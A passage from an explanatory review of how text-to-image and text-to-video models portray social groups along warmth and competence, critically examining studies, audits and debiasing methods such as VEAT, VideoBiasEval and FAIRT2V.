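| High agency: more men | no clear difference | held | no clear difference |
| High agency: lighter skin | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
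| High agency: older | reversed | held | no clear difference |
| Progressive beliefs: lighter skin | no clear difference | held | held |
| Progressive beliefs: younger | held | no clear difference | held |
| High communion: more women | no clear difference | held | held |
| High communion: lighter skin | reversed | no clear difference | reversed |
| High communion: older | reversed | reversed | no clear difference |

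Eight of the 24 predictions held and five were reversed. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 24 tests, so the adjectives did change who appeared, but the surveys predicted the direction poorly. The predictions were most accurate for gender, where half held and none were reversed. In Midjourney, "high-status" and "dominating" produced more men, while "powerless", "friendly" and "likable" produced more women.

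The reversals on skin colour are harder to explain. Both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced lighter skin for "threatening", as DALL·E 2 also did for "untrustworthy" and Stable Diffusion for "dishonest". The researchers had expected cold adjectives to produce darker skin, because American respondents rate White people as warmer than Black people. OpenAI had adjusted DALL·E 2 to diversify the people it showed, which might explain its result but can't explain Stable Diffusion's, because the company behind that model had rejected such interventions.

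Fraser and colleagues suggest that this is partly because captions often leave out traits that fit a stereotype. The choice of word matters too. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "terrorist", it produced darker-skinned faces, although a terrorist is presumably also threatening.

"Poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three models, and in Midjourney it was the only adjective with a strong tendency to do so. But the agency adjectives as a whole, which include "poor" and "wealthy", showed no clear difference in skin colour in any model. An audit that reported only the average for each dimension would have missed one of the study's most consistent stereotypes. "Poor" also describes an economic position more than a trait, so the finding may reflect what the models associate with poverty rather than with low ability. The study used 12 images per adjective, and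 the researchers call their results preliminary.

### Competence changed who appeared

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested fewer words with many more images. They preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In two rounds in March and April 2025, they generated 1,344 images with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. Of these, 576 came from the prompts "color portrait photograph of a person", "of a competent person" and "of a warm person", with 64 images per prompt from each model. The other 768 came from prompts for a man or a woman. One researcher recorded whether each trait portrait showed a man or a woman, and a second checked a fifth of the images and agreed every time.

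The researchers expected more men than women for "person", a larger share of women for "warm person" and a larger share of men for "competent person". Only the prediction about competence held. The table gives the share of women for each prompt, and its last column compares the odds of getting a man for "competent person" with those for "person".

| Model | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" | Odds ratio for men |
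|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% | no finite value |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% | 7.4 |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% | 9.03 |

The overall ratio comes from 147 men and 45 women for "competent person", against 51 men and 141 women for "person":

(147 ÷ 45) / (51 ÷ 141) = 9.03

Weinmann and colleagues describe this as a man being 9.03 times more likely to appear, but that figure applies only to the odds. The share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6%, slightly less than a threefold increase. The overall figure also combines very different models. Stable Diffusion went from mostly women to no women in 64 images, although with so few images, the true share of women could still be as high as about 5%.

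Whether Midjourney appears biased depends on the baseline. Women made up 42.2% of its output for "competent person", which didn't differ significantly from an even split, so an auditor who used equal shares as the baseline would find no bias. But compared with the model's output for "person", adding "competent" halved the share of women.

*Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. In images of scientists that Midjourney produced in 2023, competence adjectives led to more men than warmth adjectives did. That comparison can't show whether competence adjectives raised the share of men, warmth adjectives lowered it, or both. The newer study also included a prompt with no adjective, and only "competent" made a difference compared with it.

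### Why "warm" changed so little

The portraits for "person" left enough room to detect a strong effect of "warm", even though 73% of them already showed women. If "warm" had favoured women as much as "competent" favoured men, that share would have risen to about 96%, but the uncertainty in the study's estimate allows for a rise to about 80% at most. The DALL·E 3 result is stronger evidence that limited room doesn't explain the lack of a strong increase, because that model started close to an even split and its share of women fell by three points.

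Weinmann and colleagues suggest that "warm" may have brought up temperature instead of character, as in a portrait of someone in a woolly hat. Fraser and colleagues had replaced the word because of this ambiguity. Their communion adjectives, including "friendly", did favour women in two of three models. They tested earlier versions of the models, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but an auditor should at least test "friendly", "trustworthy" and "sincere" alongside "warm".

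Another possibility is that the default portrait already looks warm. When asked for a man or a woman, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion produced a smiling face nearly every time. If their portraits of "a person" smile just as often, adding "warm" to the prompt would change little. This wouldn't explain the results for Midjourney, where almost nobody smiled, yet "warm" raised the share of women by only three points.

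It is also unclear why women were so common for "person". The researchers mention that companies may have corrected for an earlier shortage of women. But Fraser and colleagues had already found mostly women in Midjourney's and Stable Diffusion's portraits of "a person" in 2022. Their explanation was that developers had tuned both models to make attractive pictures, and that Western art has long favoured images of young women. The phrase "color portrait photograph" may also produce more women than "person" alone would. The result for competence still holds, because DALL·E 3 began near an even split and still shifted towards men.

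### Smiles, tilted heads and the size of faces

Weinmann and colleagues used the prompts for a man or a woman to examine how the models showed each sex. They measured three cues that earlier research links to dominance or competence.

The researchers had planned to count smiles, but the counts hardly varied within each model. All of DALL·E 3's faces smiled, as did 97.3% of Stable Diffusion's and 0.8% of Midjourney's. So they measured how strongly the smiling faces in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion smiled. They drew a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, and averaged the angles at the corners. The angles are zero when the lips are straight and grow as the corners rise above the midpoint. A frown would also produce positive angles, so the measure works only for faces already known to smile.

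The average was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. In a symmetrical mouth six centimetres wide, those angles would put the midpoint about 9 millimetres below the corners for women and 7.5 for men. The difference looks small, but it is large relative to the variation between faces, with a d of about 0.8. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the images, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than a preregistered one.

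They measured head tilt with OpenFace, a program that locates points on a face and estimates the position of the head. Its measurements matched hand measurements almost perfectly in 30 images. Women's heads tilted sideways by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6 (d = 0.35). They measured facial prominence by dividing the area of the face by the area of the whole image. Men's faces filled 13% of the image and women's 10% (d = 0.66). Older studies had divided the height of the face by the visible height of the person, and the two methods correlated at .87 in a check of 30 images.

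| Cue | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women smile more strongly | yes | yes | almost no smiles to measure |
| Women tilt their heads more | yes, the largest difference | yes, but only slightly | no significant difference |
| Men's faces fill more of the image | yes, the largest difference | no difference | yes |

Stable Diffusion framed its portraits more tightly than the other models, which probably left little room for a difference in face size. Face size may also depend on the prompt more than the other cues do. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate 66,240 images of people from 92 occupations, in settings related and unrelated to their work. Demographic cues, clothes and tools mostly stayed the same across settings, while composition and camera framing changed the most. A difference in face size between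 portraits might therefore disappear when the people are shown doing something.

The cues are also hard to convert into scores for warmth and competence. People tend to see someone who smiles as friendlier but less dominant, so a smile can raise perceived warmth and lower the assertive side of perceived competence. The study shows that the models pose women and men differently, but nobody rated these portraits for warmth or competence. The evidence linking such poses to those perceptions comes from other research.

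### Smiling women and analytical men at work

People often smile for portraits, so pictures of people at work may better test how models use expressions. For *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) generated images of a wide range of occupations with DALL·E 3 and Ideogram in March and April 2024. In the 602 usable images, 72.9% of the women and 29.5% of the men smiled. More than half the men looked neutral or focused. Of the men, 29.8% had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with 15.6% of the women, and only four of the 192 women were going grey. The researchers summarise the pattern as a "warm female persona" and an "analytical male persona".

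Those labels are the researchers' interpretation. They treated a smile as the sign of warmth, and no viewers rated the people on warmth or competence. Still, the difference in expression is large and appeared in both models. Everyone in DALL·E 3's 2025 portraits smiled, but here only two thirds of the women and just over a quarter of the men did. An audit that used only portraits would have missed most of that gap.

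If women appear mostly as nurses and men mostly as mechanics, part of the gap may reflect how people in those jobs usually look in photographs. To check this, Leppälampi and colleagues looked only at occupations in which most workers are women. In those occupations, 82% of the women and 50% of the men in Ideogram's images smiled, compared with 72% and 40% in DALL·E 3's. The type of job therefore explains only part of the gap, although Ideogram's figure for men is based on just 26 images.

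The researchers also compared students with professors in eleven fields, which varies status while keeping the subject the same. Women made up 55% of Ideogram's students and 30% of its professors. DALL·E 3 showed one woman among 43 students and one among 43 professors. According to the stereotype content model, people infer competence from status, so the theory would predict Ideogram's lower share of women among professors. DALL·E 3 showed too few women at either level for the comparison to show whether status mattered.

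### Newer models and other wordings

The same problem affects more recent models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images from prompts that mentioned no trait, using the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. For "a person", a face-analysis program classified 99.0% of Gemini's images as women, compared with 36.2% of GPT Image's.

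Suppose an auditor added a trait word that tripled the odds of the image showing a woman in both models. In GPT Image, the share of women would rise from 36% to 63%. In Gemini, it would rise from 99.0% to 99.7%, which would be almost impossible to detect in a few hundred images. A trait that favoured men would be easier to detect in Gemini, so the test could find a stereotype linking competence with men and miss an equally strong one linking warmth with women.

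Results also depend on the neutral word in the prompt. GPT Image showed women in 0.8% of images for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". An odds ratio for "competent" could therefore change a great deal with the noun that follows it, so an auditor should use the same noun in both prompts and repeat the test with several nouns. Researchers in Munich and Darmstadt found that the strength and direction of gender bias in generated images also depend on the language of the prompt (TUM, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes*, 2025). The trait prompts described here were all in English.

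In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested 33 adjectives, including "rude" and "smart", with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and a model from Stability AI. GPT-4o scored the images for stereotypical cues, and a language model then rewrote the prompts to make the results more inclusive. The stereotype score fell by 51% for adjectives and 69% for occupations. The researchers reported a single score for all the adjectives, so their results don't show whether warmth or competence words were harder to correct. The 17 people interviewed often found the stereotypical images closer to what they had expected.

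Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) measured warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that they found larger differences between women and men in ChatGPT's output than in human-made content. That would be amplification relative to human-made content. The trait-prompt studies can't establish this because they compare a model only with itself or with an even split.

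### How a named group is portrayed

A trait prompt shows which groups a model associates with a trait, and this can differ from how the model portrays a group that the user names. In the study by Weinmann and colleagues, Stable Diffusion was the most extreme model for "competent person", producing no images of women, but it gave women's and men's faces the same prominence when the prompt named the sex. Midjourney came close to an even split for "competent person" but gave men larger faces. An audit that used only trait prompts would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from one that measured only face size.

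This method reveals little about how a model stereotypes groups that rarely appear by default. The people in Balestrio's images had an average estimated age of 26.5 in Gemini and 31.7 in GPT Image, and hardly any were elderly. If older people make up 1% of a model's output for "a person", a word that triples their odds will raise their share to only about 3%. Even if the model showed every older man as kind and confused, "a warm person" would still return mostly young faces. To find the stereotype, the auditor has to ask for an older man and rate the result.

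In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) studied depictions of disability by generating 119,680 images with 17 models, including Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT-Image-1-mini, from prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". All the models produced mostly wheelchair users when prompted for "disabled" or "mobility impaired" people. When they grouped the images by visual similarity, one large cluster consisted mainly of elderly men in wheelchairs with neutral expressions, often in parks, museums and other public places. Another consisted mainly of smiling elderly women in wheelchairs, often at home or in a café.

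The researchers also used CLIP to score the images for warmth and competence. They concluded that the models reproduce real-world stereotypes of disabled people, whom survey respondents see as warm but not competent. Trait prompts would have been unlikely to uncover any of this, since Weinmann and colleagues saw no visibly disabled person in their 1,344 images.

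## What do existing bias tests for generated video measure?

Most published bias tests for generated video measure who appears, and often only whether the person is a man or a woman. A few also measure whether a person's apparent gender stays the same from frame to frame, how strongly a neural network associates a group with pleasant things, or which part of a model produces a skew.

### Counting people

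The simplest test is to run a prompt several times and count the people in the clips. For *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), WIRED reporters wrote 25 prompts with advice from researchers and ran each one ten times in Sora. The flight attendants, nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were all women, the chief executives, college professors, political leaders and religious leaders were all men, and none of the pilots were women.

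The reporters also noted how Sora portrayed people, which larger tests have mostly left out. In the job clips, half the women smiled and none of the men did, similar to the gap Leppälampi and colleagues found in still images of workers. For "a disabled person", all ten clips showed someone sitting still in a wheelchair. The titles Sora gave these clips often described the person as "inspiring" or "empowering", although nobody was doing anything remarkable. Nine of the ten straight couples were outdoors in a park, while eight of the ten gay couples were at home, often cuddling on the couch. These details come closer to warmth and competence than the head counts do, since viewers may read a smile as friendliness and stillness as helplessness. But they are the reporters' own observations, and no viewers rated the people in the clips.

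In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) ran 12 prompts ten times each in Sora. Four of the prompts described behavioural traits, and Sora mostly showed men for "confident" and "rational" and women for "shy" and "emotional". "Confident" was one of the competence traits in the 2002 surveys by Fiske and colleagues, so this is some evidence that the link between competence and men in still images also exists in video. However, the researchers didn't run the prompt "a person" for comparison.

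They also report that Sora depicted old people as frail. But none of the 12 prompts asked for an old person, and one asked for a frail person, so the clips are better evidence that Sora depicts frail people as old. Testing the reported claim would require a prompt that asks for an old person.

Ten clips per prompt are enough to find an extreme skew but too few to measure it. If women appeared in a quarter of a model's clips for some job, a sample of ten would show only men about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ = 0.056). An audit of a dozen such jobs would have an even chance of including at least one that looked exclusively male.

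Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* covers the newer models Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo Minimax, as of October 2025. Kapwing has a commercial interest because it sells video tools that include other companies' models, although the results are unfavorable to the models. Its researchers asked for up to 25 members of an occupation in a single clip and counted them. Men made up 89% of the chief executives. The share of women was 8.67 percentage points below the American workforce in high-paying jobs and 7.01 points below in low-paying ones. A stereotype linking status with men should produce a much larger gap in high-paying jobs, so these averages look more like a general shortage of women.

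Race varied more with pay. White people made up 77% of the people shown in high-paying jobs and 54% of those shown in low-paying jobs. Kapwing compared only gender with workforce figures for each job, so these percentages don't show whether the models exaggerated the racial difference. People in the same clip may also resemble one another, which would make 25 people in one clip weaker evidence than 25 people from separate clips.

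### Gender and ethnicity across 42 activities

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test called VideoBiasEval. It uses 42 verbs, such as "bake", "pray" and "throw", that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group. Each verb appears in one prompt about "a person" and in seven prompts that add an ethnic label, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". Each model generates ten clips per prompt, or 3,360 in total.

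Three vision-language models then label the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each clip. Each model's label for the clip is the one it gives most often across the frames, and the researchers combine the three models' labels. For 400 clips, the combined labels correlated with human labels at .89 for gender and .73 for ethnicity.

The test has four main measures:

gender skew = (men − women) / (men + women)

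ethnic deviation = a group's share of the clips − 1/7

diversity = 1 − sum of the squared shares of all groups

temporal attribute stability = frames that match the clip's final label / all frames

A gender skew of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, 1 means only men, and 0.5 means three men for every woman. Ethnic deviation compares each of the seven groups' shares with an equal share. Diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen clips show people from different groups. It is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 0.86 if all seven are equally common. If the person in a clip looks like a woman in 12 of the 16 frames and like a man in the rest, gender stability is 0.75.

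### How human preferences change the skew

Cai and colleagues used these measures to study preference tuning, a common last stage of training. People see pairs of images made for the same caption and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the video model so that the reward model scores its frames higher. This is meant to make clips look better, but if the reward model gives higher scores to pictures of men, tuning can also change who appears in the clips.

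The researchers tuned one video model, a faster version of the open model VideoCrafter2, with several reward models. They had trained two of the reward models to favour one gender. They measured each reward model's gender bias as the average score it gave to images of men minus the average for women, in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Its preference for men | Gender skew of the clips | Share of men |
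|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The change was always in the direction the reward model preferred, but a stronger preference did not always produce a larger change. HPSv2.1 was close to neutral, yet it reduced the skew more than the reward model the researchers trained to favour women. This result casts doubt on Cai and colleagues' argument that a neutral reward would only reinforce the existing skew. Something else about HPSv2.1, such as a preference for a certain style of picture, may have mattered more than its gender preference.

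T2V-Turbo, a finished model, is another version of VideoCrafter2, tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models. Its skew was 0.83, up from 0.76 in VideoCrafter2. HPSv2.1 therefore contributed to a higher skew here and a much lower one in the other case, so an auditor can't predict the effect of tuning from the reward model alone.

The human choices used to train the reward models also show a less clear pattern than the tuned models do. In the dataset behind HPSv2.0, people preferred images of men for 18 of the 26 verbs with enough data. In the dataset behind PickScore, they preferred images of women for 11 of 18 verbs. If each verb were a coin toss, women would still be preferred for at least 11 of the 18 about a quarter of the time.

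The skew towards men existed before tuning. In WebVid-10M, a video dataset used to train such models, the clips for these verbs leaned slightly towards women, with a skew of −0.11. Cai and colleagues therefore suspect that the skew towards men came from the image generators the video models were built on. Relative to the video data, the models reversed the skew rather than amplifying it, but the image generators' training data would be the more relevant baseline.

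### Ethnicity and steadiness

The ethnicity results are harder to interpret. With seven groups, the lowest possible deviation is −1/7, or −0.14, for a group that never appears, but the published tables contain values as low as −0.43. These values would make sense if the researchers subtracted an equal share among only the groups that appeared in a model's clips, instead of among all seven. In that case, White people made up 89% of the clips before tuning, 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0 and 93% after tuning with HPSv2.1.

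This changes the paper's conclusion that tuning with HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people, whose deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The White share went up, and the deviation fell only because fewer groups appeared, which raised the equal share from a quarter to a half. The text also gives a deviation of −0.4352 for Latino people after this tuning, but in the table that number is the change in gender skew for clips of Latino people.

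Tuning made people's apparent ethnicity and gender steadier across frames. Before tuning, 57% of clips had the same ethnic label in every frame, compared with 71% to 83% after tuning with the three existing reward models. For gender, the figure rose from 89% to between 94% and 98%. Cai and colleagues warn that steadier clips can make a bias look more natural. This is plausible for HPSv2.0, which increased both skew and steadiness, but with HPSv2.1 apparent gender became both steadier and more balanced. Part of the increase in steadiness may come from the measurement, because vision-language models can label sharper frames more consistently.

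Temporal attribute stability is the only one of the four measures that uses time, but it doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling all 16 wouldn't change the score. A clip in which an older man starts out confused and ends up fixing the coffee machine would have perfect stability for gender and ethnicity whether it was played forwards or backwards.

All the video models in this study are older open ones, several generations behind the Veo and Kling models available in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current products. The method is easier to apply to newer models, because anyone with access to a video model can run the same 336 prompts.

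### Testing associations with pleasantness

The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) of Sun and colleagues measures whether clips of one group resemble pleasant clips more than clips of another group do. It doesn't count the people in the clips. VEAT adapts a test for word embeddings, which itself adapts a psychological test of how quickly people pair groups with pleasant and unpleasant words.

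The researchers generated 3,660 five-second clips with Sora, in 122 sets of 30. Sora had no public API at the time, so they typed in the prompts by hand. The prompt for people was "A video of the face of a ___ on a gray background". They represented pleasantness with clips generated from words such as "love", "heaven" and "friend", and unpleasantness with clips generated from words such as "murder", "filth" and "grief".

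CLIP then turned 20 frames of each clip into embeddings, and the researchers averaged them into one embedding per clip. They compared clips by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. For each clip E, with A as the pleasant clips and B as the unpleasant ones:

s(E) = average similarity of E to A − average similarity of E to B

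To compare two groups of clips, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s in X and Y together

If women's clips had an average s of 0.03 and men's had 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02, d would be 1. Because the standard deviation covers both groups, it grows with the gap between them, and d can't go much above 2. A value near 1 therefore indicates a larger gap than the same value of an ordinary Cohen's d, which uses the spread within each group.

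In each row of the table, Sora's clips of the first group were closer to pleasantness.

| Comparison | d |
|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.54 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women and men | 1.07 |
| European American men and African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women and European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women and European American men | 1.35 |
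| African American women and European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The gap between races appears among men but not among women. A single score for race or for gender would not show this.

CLIP may partly respond to brightness. Clips of "murder" and "grief" are probably darker than clips of "heaven", so darker skin alone could bring a face closer to the unpleasant set. But brightness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because African American women should then also score lower than European American women, and they didn't.

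To validate the method, the researchers compared its results with human ratings of how pleasant ten kinds of picture are, and found a correlation of .91. They deliberately chose five very pleasant themes, such as lakes and rainbows, and five very unpleasant ones, such as war and tumours. The correlation shows that the method can separate very pleasant pictures from very unpleasant ones, but it is weaker evidence that the method can rank two faces on a gray background.

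### Jobs, prizes and white coats

For occupations and awards, the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant sets with clips of men and women, or of European Americans and African Americans. Across 17 occupations, the scores for race correlated at .83 with the share of White workers, compared with .93 for gender.

The results for awards are less informative because they cover only seven, the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award. The correlation was .88 between the gender scores and the share of male laureates, and .99 between the race scores and the share of laureates who weren't Black. With so few awards, a correlation of .88 is compatible with a true value from about .4 to .98. The race correlation is less reliable than it looks because four of the awards have no Black laureates and a fifth has one. It therefore depends heavily on the Peace Prize, with 12 Black laureates out of 111,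 and the Literature Prize, with 4 out of 121.

Clothing also distorts the scores. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of Sora's 30 clips of doctors, yet the gender score for doctors was −0.04, which indicates almost no association. The doctors wore medical clothing and the men and women in the comparison clips didn't, so the similarities reflected clothes as well as gender. When the researchers compared the clips with male and female doctors instead, the score rose above 0.8. Other occupations with distinctive clothes could have the same problem, and the researchers calculated the main correlations from uncorrected scores.

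Averaging the frames discards their order, so a face that goes from a frown to a smile gets the same score as one that goes from a smile to a frown. Sun and colleagues justify the averaging by noting that the faces in their clips, shown on a gray background, hardly move. As a further check, they generated 30 clips of people in richer scenes, such as a librarian putting a book back on a shelf. Human raters mostly found the expected genders and races, but they labelled only who appeared, so the check doesn't show whether the pleasantness scores would still be valid in clips with more movement.

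### Pleasantness is neither warmth nor competence

Warmth and competence are both pleasant qualities, so a higher pleasantness score could come from either. If pleasantness were the sum of the two, a group rated 1.5 points above average in warmth and 0.5 below in competence would score 1, and so would a group rated 0.5 above average in both. An auditor therefore can't recover a group's warmth and competence ratings from its pleasantness score alone.

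VEAT can give nearly the same number to biases that have different consequences for the people portrayed. In its results for Sora, women exceeded men by 1.07 and European Americans exceeded African Americans by 1.13. Sora might have shown women as friendly but not especially capable, which would be a mixed stereotype, and European Americans as both friendly and capable, which would be plain favouritism.

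VEAT's word lists may also make it measure warmth more than competence, along with much that is neither. The pleasant list includes "friend", "loyal" and "love", which relate to warmth, but no word for ability. It also includes "health" and "freedom", which fit neither dimension. An auditor could replace the two lists with words for warmth and competence, but the problems with clothing and the order of frames would remain.

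### Asking the model to be fair

Both studies of Sora also tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. Sun and colleagues added a request to the prompts for occupations and awards: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version replaced "output" with "response".

The scores moved towards women and Black people across the occupations and awards. Scores for jobs that Sora had associated with men or White people came close to zero. For janitors, postal workers and security guards, the race score went past zero, and the clips were now closer to those of African Americans. Nurses and elementary school teachers, already associated with women, became more strongly associated with them. The gender score for the Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, depending on the wording, a small change in the wrong direction.

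The request seems to shift the scores for every prompt in the same direction, whichever way they leaned before. Whether this is overshooting also depends on the baseline. About 18% of American janitors are Black and 61% are White, so a score on the Black side of zero is further from both the makeup of the workforce and an even split.

Telling Sora that a person could be either gender had no visible effect. Nadeem and colleagues used the prompt "A CEO working. It could be male or female" and got ten men in ten clips. Naming the gender, as in "a male nurse", did produce the requested gender. Naming other attributes was less reliable in WIRED's tests. Seven of the ten clips for "a fat person running" showed people who clearly weren't fat, and four of the ten for "a white person running" showed a Black runner in white clothes. Users who try to avoid a stereotype by describing a person exactly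 may therefore not get the person they described.

None of these tests checked whether the portrayal changed along with the person, for example whether nurses of either gender smiled less often.

### Tracing the skew to the text encoder

In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the video model's text encoder, which turns the prompt into an embedding, to look for the source of the skew. If the embedding for "a CEO is working" is closer to the one for "a male CEO is working" than to the one for "a female CEO is working", it biases each denoising step towards men, although the prompt doesn't mention gender.

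The researchers measured this for 16 occupations with CLIP's text encoder. They combined the differences between the "male" and "female" prompts into a single gender axis and calculated how far each neutral prompt leaned along it:

gender leaning = neutral prompt's embedding · gender axis

The dot is the inner product, which is larger when two directions agree more closely. The researchers then generated 100 clips for each of four occupations with Open-Sora, an open video model. The clips showed mostly men as CEOs and doctors and mostly women as nurses and teachers, matching the gender each occupation leaned toward in the encoder. Four occupations can't establish much of a correlation, especially since the researchers chose two that leaned male and two that leaned female.

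Changing the embedding is a stronger test. If the skew comes from the encoder, correcting the embedding should reduce it without any retraining. FAIRT2V replaces the neutral embedding with a point on the arc between the explicitly male and female versions:

new embedding = [sin(λθ) · v₁ + sin((1 − λ)θ) · v₂] / sin θ

Here v₁ is the embedding for the gender that dominates the occupation, v₂ is the embedding for the other gender, and θ is the angle between them. A λ of 0.5 gives the midpoint. The closer the original prompt was to v₁, the smaller λ becomes and the more weight v₂ gets. The model uses the new embedding only in the early denoising steps, which determine who the person is, and then uses the original embedding in the later steps, which add the details.

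To score the result, the researchers compared the distribution of men and women, p, with an even split, q:

score = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score is 0 for an even gender split and 0.216 if everyone has the same gender. The table also converts each score into the approximate share of the more common gender. It uses human labels of 60 clips per occupation.

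| Occupation | Score before | Score after | More common gender before | More common gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.216 | 0.045 | 100% | 79% |
| Doctor | 0.153 | 0.017 | 96% | 68% |
| Nurse | 0.192 | 0.023 | 99% | 71% |
| Teacher | 0.009 | 0.007 | 63% | 62% |

The correction had an effect, which supports the claim that the encoder contributes to the skew. The skew may also have other sources, since editing the embedding could offset a skew that arises later in the model. Because the score ignores direction, it does not show whether 79% of the CEOs were still men or whether most were now women.

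The same weakness affects a second experiment, in which the researchers edited the embeddings of Open-Sora's other text encoder, T5, instead of CLIP's. The average score for CEOs and doctors was 0.122, compared with 0.121 for the unmodified model. The researchers interpret this as a severe overcorrection, which may be right, but the score alone can't distinguish an overcorrection from no correction. In either case, the method worked only on CLIP, so it may not help with video models that rely on T5.

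The automatic labels, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly agreed with the human ones. But for teachers, the automatic score rose from 0.007 to 0.021 while the human score fell slightly. With 60 clips, that rise amounts to about five clips.

A much simpler method, adding "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random, gave a more even split. Its human-labelled scores were 0.006 or lower for all four occupations. Zhong and colleagues prefer their own method because its clips looked better, and most participants in a small user study agreed.

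### What the tests cover

The table shows which parts of a stereotype each test measures.

| Test | Who appears | Portrayal | Change over time | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | yes | smiles, clothes, settings | only whether disabled people moved | smiles, unrated | no |
| Nadeem and colleagues | yes | a few remarks, no counts | no | no | who appears for "confident" and "rational" |
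| Kapwing | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Cai and colleagues | yes | no | only whether gender and ethnicity stay constant | no | no |
| Sun and colleagues | indirectly | pleasantness | no | mixed into pleasantness | mixed into pleasantness |
| Zhong and colleagues | yes, gender only | no | no | no | no |

Two other projects examine aspects of video that these tests omit. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) examined movement and found that none of the leading tools' clips showed the dance the reporters had asked for, though this measures accuracy, not stereotyping. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) extends a test of stereotyped stories to video, using prompts that describe a situation between people.

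As of December 2026, no published audit appears to score generated video for both warmth and competence. The closest is the study of disability by Lichtenberg and colleagues, which examined only still images. It used CLIP to compare them with descriptions such as "trustworthy" and "selfish" for warmth, and "smart" and "ignorant" for competence.

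## What do movement, plot and sound add to a stereotype?

A portrait can show an older man beside a pool of spilled coffee. A clip can also show why it spilled. He might have forgotten what he was doing, or his grandson might have bumped his arm, and only the first makes him look less competent. Viewers may also judge people in a clip by who helps whom, who succeeds, how they move and how they sound. Psychologists have studied movement and voices for decades, but research on plots in generated pictures is very recent.

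### Movement

For *Perceiving female physical attractiveness and expressive traits from body features*, Gao, Pell and colleagues (2025) filmed 15 young women talking about their home towns, once neutrally and once with passion. They removed the sound, covered the women's heads and cut 60 five-second clips. Then 54 people at a Chinese university rated the clips on nine traits related to warmth, such as "gentle" and "compassionate". These people also rated photographs of the same women in various poses.

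The passionate clips scored about one point higher than the neutral ones on a seven-point scale. Hand gestures accounted for 19% of the variation in the ratings, and body measurements for 6%. In the photographs, neither the measurements nor the poses the researchers coded predicted warmth. The women posed for the photographs but spoke in the clips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of movement. Still, it suggests that an auditor who looks only at single frames could miss cues that viewers use to judge warmth.

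The way people walk can affect how warm they seem. Thoresen, Vuong and Atkinson (2012), in *First impressions*, recorded 26 people walking and showed each as 13 white dots on a black background, which hid their faces and clothes. Observers largely agreed on who seemed warm, and they rated walkers who moved their torso and limbs more expansively as warmer. When the researchers exaggerated or reduced this movement by up to 20%, warmth ratings rose and fell with it. The impressions didn't match how the walkers described their own personalities, but that matters less for a generated clip, which shows no real person to misjudge.

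The walkers were about 20, but other observers' average guesses of their ages ranged from 23 to 57. Walkers who looked older also seemed less warm. A video model that gives older people a narrow, restrained walk might therefore make them look colder than surveys would predict, since surveys find that older people are stereotyped as warm.

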